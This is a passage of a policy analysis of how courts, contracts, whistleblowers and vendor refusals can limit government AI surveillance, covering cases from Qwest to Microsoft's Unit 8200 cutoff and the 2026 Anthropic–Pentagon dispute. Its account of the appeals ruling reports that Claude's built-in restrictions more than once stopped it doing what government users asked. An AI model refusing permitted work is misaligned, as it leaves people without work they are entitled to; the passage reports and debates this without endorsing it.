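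In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a county could not sue drug companies for breaching their agreements with the government. The agreements capped the prices the companies charged certain clinics, and the county, which ran some of the clinics, alleged overcharging. The Court's reason was that the agreements only repeated duties in a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue. Much of OpenAI's published contract language also repeats existing law, so outsiders who sue to enforce it could face the same problem. A contract could avoid this by expressly giving people the right to sue, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to sign such a contract.

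### Standing and state secrets

The marchers could rely on the Constitution instead. They would first need standing, which means showing that the government has harmed them personally or is about to.

In the late 1960s, the Army's intelligence staff gathered information on civilian protesters. Some of those affected sued, saying the surveillance discouraged them from speaking out. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), holding that a general chill on speech was not enough to sue without a specific harm, present or threatened.

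*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made standing even harder to establish. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to people abroad who were likely targets. Some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Court, again by five to four, said that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs were guessing about whom the government would target. It also said they couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might never happen.

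Suppose the public learned from the auditor that the Army had profiled 900 of the 10,000 marchers. Each marcher would have a 9% chance of being one of them, which is unlikely to satisfy *Clapper*. A group that counted all 10,000 as members would also have difficulty, because in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) the Court rejected the kind of statistical argument that some members must have been harmed, and required groups to identify one who had been. A clause requiring the department to notify anyone it profiled in breach would give those people their evidence, though the department would no doubt resist such a clause.

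Leaks can also give plaintiffs the evidence they need to sue. One of the first documents Edward Snowden leaked was a court order for Verizon's phone records. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had collected its records. It sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection programme.

A plaintiff with standing may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had sent an informant to spy on their mosques because of their religion. They argued that the privilege had been replaced by a FISA procedure in which a judge privately examines surveillance records, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Court did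 not decide whether the privilege should end their case, but its ruling removed their best way of getting a judge to look at the evidence.

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, got further on standing in its lawsuit over the NSA's upstream collection. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that it had enough evidence of standing to go to trial on that issue, but dismissed the case because the NSA couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets. A lawsuit over an AI model on a classified network would probably face the same objection, because the logs, the data and perhaps the model's instructions would be secret.

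### Challenges in criminal cases

Criminal defendants have an advantage over other people because the government must tell them if it plans to use evidence from FISA surveillance against them. In *Clapper*, the government's lawyer cited this duty to show that someone could challenge Section 702 in court. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence against them came from Section 702 surveillance.

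Agron Hasbajrami was one of those defendants. The FBI arrested him in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He was already serving a 15-year sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal. In 2019 an appeals court held that the collection was lawful but sent the case back for the lower court to examine further the FBI's searches of the stored messages.

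In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2025), a partly redacted opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York became the first court to rule that such searches need a warrant. The government had argued that foreign intelligence searches are exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge answered that the FBI had searched over many months with no emergency, and that the government never explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it.

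Hasbajrami still gained nothing from it. The judge allowed the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011 and could not have known that they needed a warrant. The appeals court heard the case again on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026) and does not seem to have ruled by early December. If it upholds the decision, the FISA Court could keep approving warrantless searches, but trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude evidence from those searches.

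A defendant can get a court to examine secret surveillance, which an AI company or a protester worried about being watched usually can't do. In this case the review took more than 13 years, and it happened only because the government prosecuted the defendant and eventually told him about the evidence. The Army won't charge most of the people it profiles with a crime. FISA's duty to notify defendants also doesn't cover data bought from a broker or a model's summary of that data.

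### Protected whistleblowing

An engineer who works beside the analysts may know about the profiles before her company does. Section 4701 of Title 10 protects defence contractors' employees who report gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a contract. She can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager at her company who handles misconduct, among others. If her employer punishes her, she can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and, if that fails or takes too long, sue in federal court.

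A breach of the vendor's clause might count as abuse of authority even if the profiles were legal, because the law defines the term to include arbitrary conduct inconsistent with "the successful performance" of a contract. That argument is untested for an AI usage limit. The law also leaves the secrecy rules in force, so she would need to be careful about whom she told.

She has weaker protection if she works for the NSA or another intelligence agency. Section 4701 excludes those contracts, and a separate law that forbids reprisals leaves enforcement to the president instead of the courts. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff and contractors report serious problems to Congress through the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it on. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the advice of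 Justice Department lawyers, missed that deadline for a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. Congress got the complaint only after the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed.

Using official channels doesn't always protect whistleblowers. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine a wasteful NSA data project and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

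Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, was free to describe publicly what he had seen at work, unlike OpenAI's engineers on the Pentagon's classified networks, because he had no clearance and had never signed a secrecy agreement with the government. In 2006 he gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation documents about a locked room in San Francisco where, he said, AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA.

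## Companies that refused or cut off surveillance customers before 2026

A company can refuse to supply a surveillance customer instead of going to court. Between 2001 and 2025, Qwest, Yahoo, Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft each refused or cut off a government agency or a firm that sold to one. In most of these cases the surveillance continued, because the agency found another supplier or got a court order.

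### Qwest and the NSA, 2001 to 2008

In autumn 2001 the NSA asked Qwest, a phone company serving 14 western and midwestern states, for its customers' call records. The request was apparently part of Stellar Wind, the secret programme that bypassed FISA. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal authority. His lawyer said in 2006 that the agency had none and did not want to seek any. Nacchio refused, the lawyer said, because he thought handing over the records would break federal privacy law.

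The public learned of Qwest's refusal in May 2006, when *USA Today* described a huge NSA database of domestic calls. The newspaper reported that Qwest had suggested taking the request to the FISA Court, but the NSA declined and hinted that Qwest might lose future classified work. Nacchio left the company in 2002, and his successor ended the talks with the NSA in 2004.

Qwest held the records, so its refusal kept them out of the database. But the programme continued because AT&T was cooperating. If a Qwest customer in Denver called an AT&T customer in New York, AT&T might well have its own record of the call.

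Customers and civil liberties groups filed about 40 lawsuits over the companies' cooperation with the NSA. In July 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful and authorized by the President. A federal judge dismissed the main group of cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity law in 2011. As a result, the companies that had helped the NSA paid no damages, and Qwest received no benefit for refusing.

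Nacchio claims that the NSA punished Qwest by withholding secret government contracts after he rejected a request in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. A jury convicted him in 2007 of insider trading over shares he had sold in 2001. He said he had been confident about Qwest's finances because he expected the contracts. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence he wanted to use, so nobody has tested the claim in public.

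### Yahoo's court challenge, 2007 and 2008

The Protect America Act, a temporary law passed in August 2007, let the government order email companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo refused to comply with the orders it received, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment.

In April 2008, Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo tried to wait until its appeal was decided, and the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks. Yahoo began handing over data in May and lost the appeal in August.

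The appeals court let Yahoo argue on its users' behalf because the act allowed companies to challenge directives. But the judges said Yahoo had shown no evidence of actual harm. Yahoo could hardly have shown any, because it knew whose messages it was handing over but not what the agencies did with them. The court also accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of Americans' messages collected incidentally. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the FBI's large number of later searches of stored Section 702 messages.

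In January 2009 the court published a censored opinion that did not name Yahoo. Other companies could see that a company had fought and lost, but the government did not release most of the case file until 2014. In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly scanned all its users' incoming email in 2015 to comply with a demand from US intelligence officials. According to Reuters, Yahoo's executives decided not to fight it partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading.

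### Geofeedia and Dataminr, 2016

Twitter and Facebook controlled streams of social media posts that smaller companies analyzed and sold to government agencies. Twitter's rules prohibited those companies from selling its data for surveillance. Twitter owned about 5% of Dataminr, which searched public tweets for signs of breaking news. In May 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter had made Dataminr stop serving US intelligence agencies after a pilot arranged through In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture capital fund.

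Geofeedia sold police a product that put social media posts on a map. The ACLU of Northern California obtained emails through public records requests in which the company promoted the product for monitoring protests and claimed more than 500 customers in law enforcement and public safety. Facebook and Instagram cut off its access to their data in September 2016, and Twitter did the same in October, on the day the ACLU published the emails. Geofeedia laid off about half its staff within weeks.

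Government agencies kept buying similar services. In November 2016, six months after the report about the intelligence agencies, the FBI announced that it was hiring Dataminr. Dataminr said the FBI would get only a limited news alert product. The FBI used Dataminr until the end of 2020 and then switched to a competitor, ZeroFox.

The Intercept reported in 2020 that Dataminr had alerted police to the locations of protests over the killing of George Floyd, and in 2023 that the US Marshals had received its alerts about abortion rights protests. Dataminr denied that its alerts amounted to surveillance. Twitter had cut off the intelligence agencies, but its ban on "surveillance" left unclear whether police could receive a protest's location as news. It is also unclear whether the intelligence agencies found an equally good replacement.

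### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2021 to 2026

Microsoft's decision to switch off services to an Israeli military intelligence unit is the closest precedent for an AI company enforcing a usage policy. Microsoft had a written ban on mass surveillance, and it ran the servers.

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects, but on Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people. Sources described a goal of "a million calls an hour". These details come from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published on 6 August 2025 as part of a joint investigation with the *Guardian* and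 the Hebrew news site Local Call.

The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The *Guardian* obtained internal Microsoft documents, which suggested the company held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units rented Microsoft's cloud services, so it is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza and find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several insisted the recordings had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

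Earlier that year, in May, Microsoft (2025) had reported that a review, including interviews with dozens of employees, found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. Yet Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 almost daily in early 2022. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the files were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft said it had been unaware that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians.

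On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

### What Microsoft could see

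The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and staff messages and did not open the ministry's files, according to Smith (2025) in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

He was describing a promise, and did not say whether Microsoft was also technically unable to read the files. The promise is good for most customers, since a hospital would not want its cloud provider reading patients' records whenever someone complained. But it meant that Microsoft could measure how much data the ministry stored but could not confirm what the data was. An AI company that hosts its own model could have the same difficulty unless its contract lets it read requests.

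Microsoft had even less information about systems outside its own cloud. It said in May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli ministry did on other companies' clouds.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* noted that no one had yet examined the contents of the data. Microsoft promised to improve its reviews of national security contracts before signing them and had already set up a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously.

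Microsoft also promised to look at how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). These employees, like an AI company's cleared engineers at the Pentagon, may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing.

### Where the recordings went

Much of the data had probably left before Microsoft acted. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had held up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in the Netherlands and moved them out of the country in early August, within days of the first article (quoted by the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, 2025). Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the recordings on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, so the destination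 is unconfirmed.

Microsoft may have made the move easier. Whistleblowers gave the Irish Council for Civil Liberties screenshots that allegedly show Microsoft raising the ministry's data transfer limits, and the council says the transfer could not have happened so fast otherwise. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, eight days before Microsoft opened its second review, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). If the unit moved 8,000 terabytes in a week, the data flowed at an average of about 13 gigabytes a second, which Microsoft could have noticed from its traffic figures without opening any files.

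Microsoft said that the transfer was the customer's choice and "in no way impeded our investigation", according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). That may be true of an investigation that was never going to read the recordings, but the transfer would impede a regulator who wanted to read them. Ireland's data protection authority was assessing the complaint in December 2025.

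A contract could forbid large exports and deletions while a complaint is open. An agency would object, with some reason, to a supplier keeping its intelligence files during a war. A more acceptable version might let the agency copy its data but require the supplier to preserve a sealed copy for an independent auditor.

Military officials said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data and lost nothing, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*. A US court case suggests that this was not true of every file. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi of taking part in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and their evidence includes six recorded phone calls. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reportedly told the FBI that it had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked it. This claim comes from *EVIDENCE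 AT RISK* in The Yeshiva World, a minor outlet, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed it. If it is right, the cutoff went beyond mass surveillance and also affected evidence about a named suspect in a specific crime.

The cutoff was otherwise narrow. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and kept most of its contract with the Israeli military. Microsoft confirmed in its June 2026 summary that it still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation.

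### Comparing the cases

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them became public. There may be no record of cases in which an agency quietly dropped a project because a supplier objected, or in which a company quietly complied. Accounts of what happened afterwards often come from interested parties, such as the Israeli officials who said they had lost nothing.

| Case | How the company learned of the use | What it controlled | Substitutes | Result |
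|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest | The NSA asked for records | Its customers' call records | Other phone companies | The programme continued without Qwest's records |
| Yahoo | The government served directives | Its users' email | None for Yahoo accounts | Yahoo complied under a court order |
| Dataminr | Probably through its own business ties (Twitter) | The stream of tweets | Unclear for intelligence agencies | Intelligence agencies lost the service; the FBI and police received alerts |
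| Geofeedia | The ACLU found emails | Streams of posts | Other monitoring products | Geofeedia shrank; police monitoring continued |
| Microsoft | Journalists had inside sources | The servers | Other clouds and the military's own servers | Some services ended; the data reportedly moved |

Qwest and Yahoo knew what the government wanted because the government had to ask them for each set of data. Microsoft had already given Unit 8200 the means to store whatever data it chose, and outsiders exposed the project only more than three years after it began. An AI company that has delivered a model is in much the same position as Microsoft, which is a reason to agree on the limits before delivery.

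Every company that cut off a customer still controlled servers or data the customer needed, unlike an AI vendor whose model runs on an isolated network.

A company's control over its service was not enough to stop surveillance when the customer could go elsewhere. The NSA could turn to other phone companies, and Unit 8200 could reportedly turn to Amazon. Only Yahoo could supply the email in its users' accounts, but that also gave the government a reason to compel it. Geofeedia's business suffered most, probably because three social networks cut it off within about a month and it had no comparable source of posts.

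A surveillance agency could replace an AI model more easily than Unit 8200 could replace Azure, because it would keep its own files and could send them to a different model without having to move 8,000 terabytes of data. A refusal by one AI company would therefore probably delay a surveillance project, as the Pentagon's slow move off Claude suggests, but not prevent it.

In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) argues that companies have an important role because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. He also warns that frequent cutoffs could lead agencies to stop relying on private suppliers, particularly foreign ones.

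Israel also had much less power over Microsoft than the US government has over an American company. The US government can pass laws, compel production and withhold contracts across many agencies, and in 2026 it acted against Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits.

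## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans caused no recorded trouble for about two years. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI got awards of the same size. By March 2026, Pentagon officials were calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

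### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December to 4 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later described these private negotiations as respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

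Both sides were blunter in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum on 9 January, and Amodei published an essay the same month calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to buy from and too important to lose.

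On 26 February Amodei answered in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The blacklisting and the rival agreements

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out.

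A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant a company that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

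The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received Hegseth's letter about the designation the same day, and the two sides did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

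OpenAI had signed its own classified agreement on 27 February. xAI also accepted "any lawful use", and Google amended its contract in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, and Anthropic was not one of them.

### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It brought the rest of its case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

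On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and one of the designations. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called the decision "a disgrace". The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides then asked the appeals court in San Francisco to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

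The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, which Hegseth had made under section 4713 of Title 41, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They put off deciding whether the designation was legal, but their refusal let the Pentagon keep removing Claude while Lin's injunction was in force.

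### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour without a trial. She relied on three main grounds.

The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

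She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by publicly branding it a security risk without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. Notice could have made a difference, because the main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic would switch off or alter Claude during an operation, and the company had no way to do either on the Pentagon's systems.

Finally, the designation didn't fit its legal basis, section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment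 came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept a limit on surveillance. The department could still choose another vendor, lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and keep demanding "any lawful use" from other vendors. The ruling protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits more than the limits themselves. Lin also counted the company's private objections as protected speech, but a vendor that refused only in private would probably have less evidence of why the government had punished it.

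### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That section comes from a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes two of the facts he cited: Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

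Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The refusals discussed in her case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped resolve them. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software supplier. Nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection.

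The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Competitors' models are also black boxes, but Anthropic differed by insisting on the limits. Reuters reports that the majority found it reasonable to designate the company after it refused to drop them.

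This part of the decision worries other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

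In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the threats it meant to address support the opposite reading. His objection has merit, since few people would describe an open disagreement over a contract as manipulating a product. Still, the 2018 law's wording gives the Pentagon more latitude than section 3252 did, so the two rulings conflict more on the facts than on the law.

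Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against Lin's August ruling.

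| Measure | What it did | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 4713 | Bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

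The last measure may have a broader effect in practice than its text requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many contractors stop out of caution, they will achieve part of what Hegseth intended with his unlawful order.

### Who should set the limit?

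The Pentagon's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives", as Hegseth put it. This is a serious point even for people who support Anthropic's limits, because the owner of another vendor might dislike an ally and refuse to let the company's model help defend it, and voters could not remove that owner. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks.

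Elections are a weaker check on secret surveillance, though. Voters could not judge Stellar Wind in 2004, because it was still secret.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that such surveillance is illegal (quoted by WFMD). If both claims are true, a clause forbidding it should have restricted the Pentagon very little. The Pentagon's best reply is that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning, so a vendor could use the clause to dispute lawful work. But Parnell's claim about the law was too broad, because the government believes it may buy Americans' location data without a warrant. His statement also does not bind the next secretary.

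The third argument was that a supplier must not be able to interfere with operations. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. No commander could accept that during a missile attack. The argument is much weaker for surveillance, because an agency that wants to profile a million Americans can usually wait a day for an answer.

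*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon against Lin's decision. Thayer works at a think tank allied with Trump and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a vendor selling a model the military depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

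Anthropic answered that it was controlling only what it sold. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law was not written to address. He also said Claude was not safe for this work, judging by its training and testing. In his public statement, he said the company had never objected to particular military operations and accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

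Amodei is right that the law lags behind the technology, as the example of profiling marchers from purchased data shows. That doesn't mean a supplier should fill the gap, and a company that sets its own limits can also drop them when it needs the money. But until Congress acts, somebody has to decide whether the model may be used for such profiling, and a contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves that decision to the agency that wants to do it.

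Hegseth said Anthropic was asking for a "veto", but whether that is accurate depends on which limit he meant. The surveillance ban was a contractual promise that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce through the software. Claude's trained refusals come closer to a veto because they can stop a task. The Pentagon could have agreed to the ban and still demanded a model without those refusals.

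### What Anthropic won and lost

Anthropic refused the clause and was not forced to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. It also won back the right to sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for work unconnected with the department's systems. But it lost the Pentagon as a customer. By early October the department had told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software that Palantir runs for the military.

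The break may not have been complete. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it offered to selected users for finding security flaws. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos that month. It is unclear whether the NSA has stopped using it. White House officials also met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on the model. The government seems to have been willing to deal with Anthropic when the company had a model no competitor could match.

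Anthropic risked losing far more than the contract was worth. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum average yearly value. Lin's injunction prevented much of that loss. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

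It is hard to show that the refusal protected anyone from surveillance. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after the break, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its limits in that time. The department then moved the work to companies whose published or reported terms are mostly weaker. The refusal's main benefit may be OpenAI's addition of 2 March, since the protests that preceded it might not have happened if Anthropic had quietly accepted the clause.

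The dispute will probably discourage other companies from refusing. A vendor that refuses might recover its civilian business in court, but after September the refusal itself may justify excluding it from defence work.

### Could vendors hold out together?

Hegseth could manage without Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If every company with a comparable model had insisted on the same ban, he would have had to accept it, compel one of them to supply a model, or do without the best models. He could hardly have designated all of them as supply chain risks in the middle of a war.

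However, the companies would find it difficult to stay united. If the four with $200 million awards all refused, and the Pentagon offered the whole $800 million to whichever gave in first, each would have a strong reason to give in before the others. The group would also have to include the makers of every good substitute. Even then, the Pentagon could fall back on a model whose weights anyone can download, and it might accept a somewhat worse model to avoid the limit.

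Antitrust law would also constrain the companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to sell. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal, even though the only customer was a government and the lawyers said they were defending their clients' rights.

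AI companies could argue that their case is different, because they would not be asking for more money. A court might then weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. But it might not accept good intentions as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. A judge could say the same about competition to supply surveillance tools. The Justice Department, which brings criminal antitrust cases, is also part of the administration whose demand the companies would be resisting.

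Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby Congress and argue in court together. CCIA and three other trade associations filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. A company may also copy a competitor's published clause, as long as it decides to do so alone. For example, if Anthropic published a precise limit on profiling, OpenAI and Google could each independently adopt it.

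Each company could still abandon the limit when the Pentagon objected, and in 2026 most of Anthropic's competitors accepted the department's standard instead. A formal exemption for a joint surveillance clause would need the support of Congress or the administration. If Congress were willing to provide one, it could more simply write the limit into law, which would bind the agencies no matter which vendor they chose.

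## Laws and outside oversight that could back a contract

A law against profiling people in the United States with AI would bind the Army whichever company supplied the model. It would also narrow existing contracts that permit "lawful use", without renegotiation, because a use Congress has banned is not lawful. An auditor who found 900 illegal profiles could report them to an inspector general as a violation of law instead of a contract dispute. Several bills introduced in 2026 would do part of this, though most cover only the Defense Department.

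### A ban on defined uses

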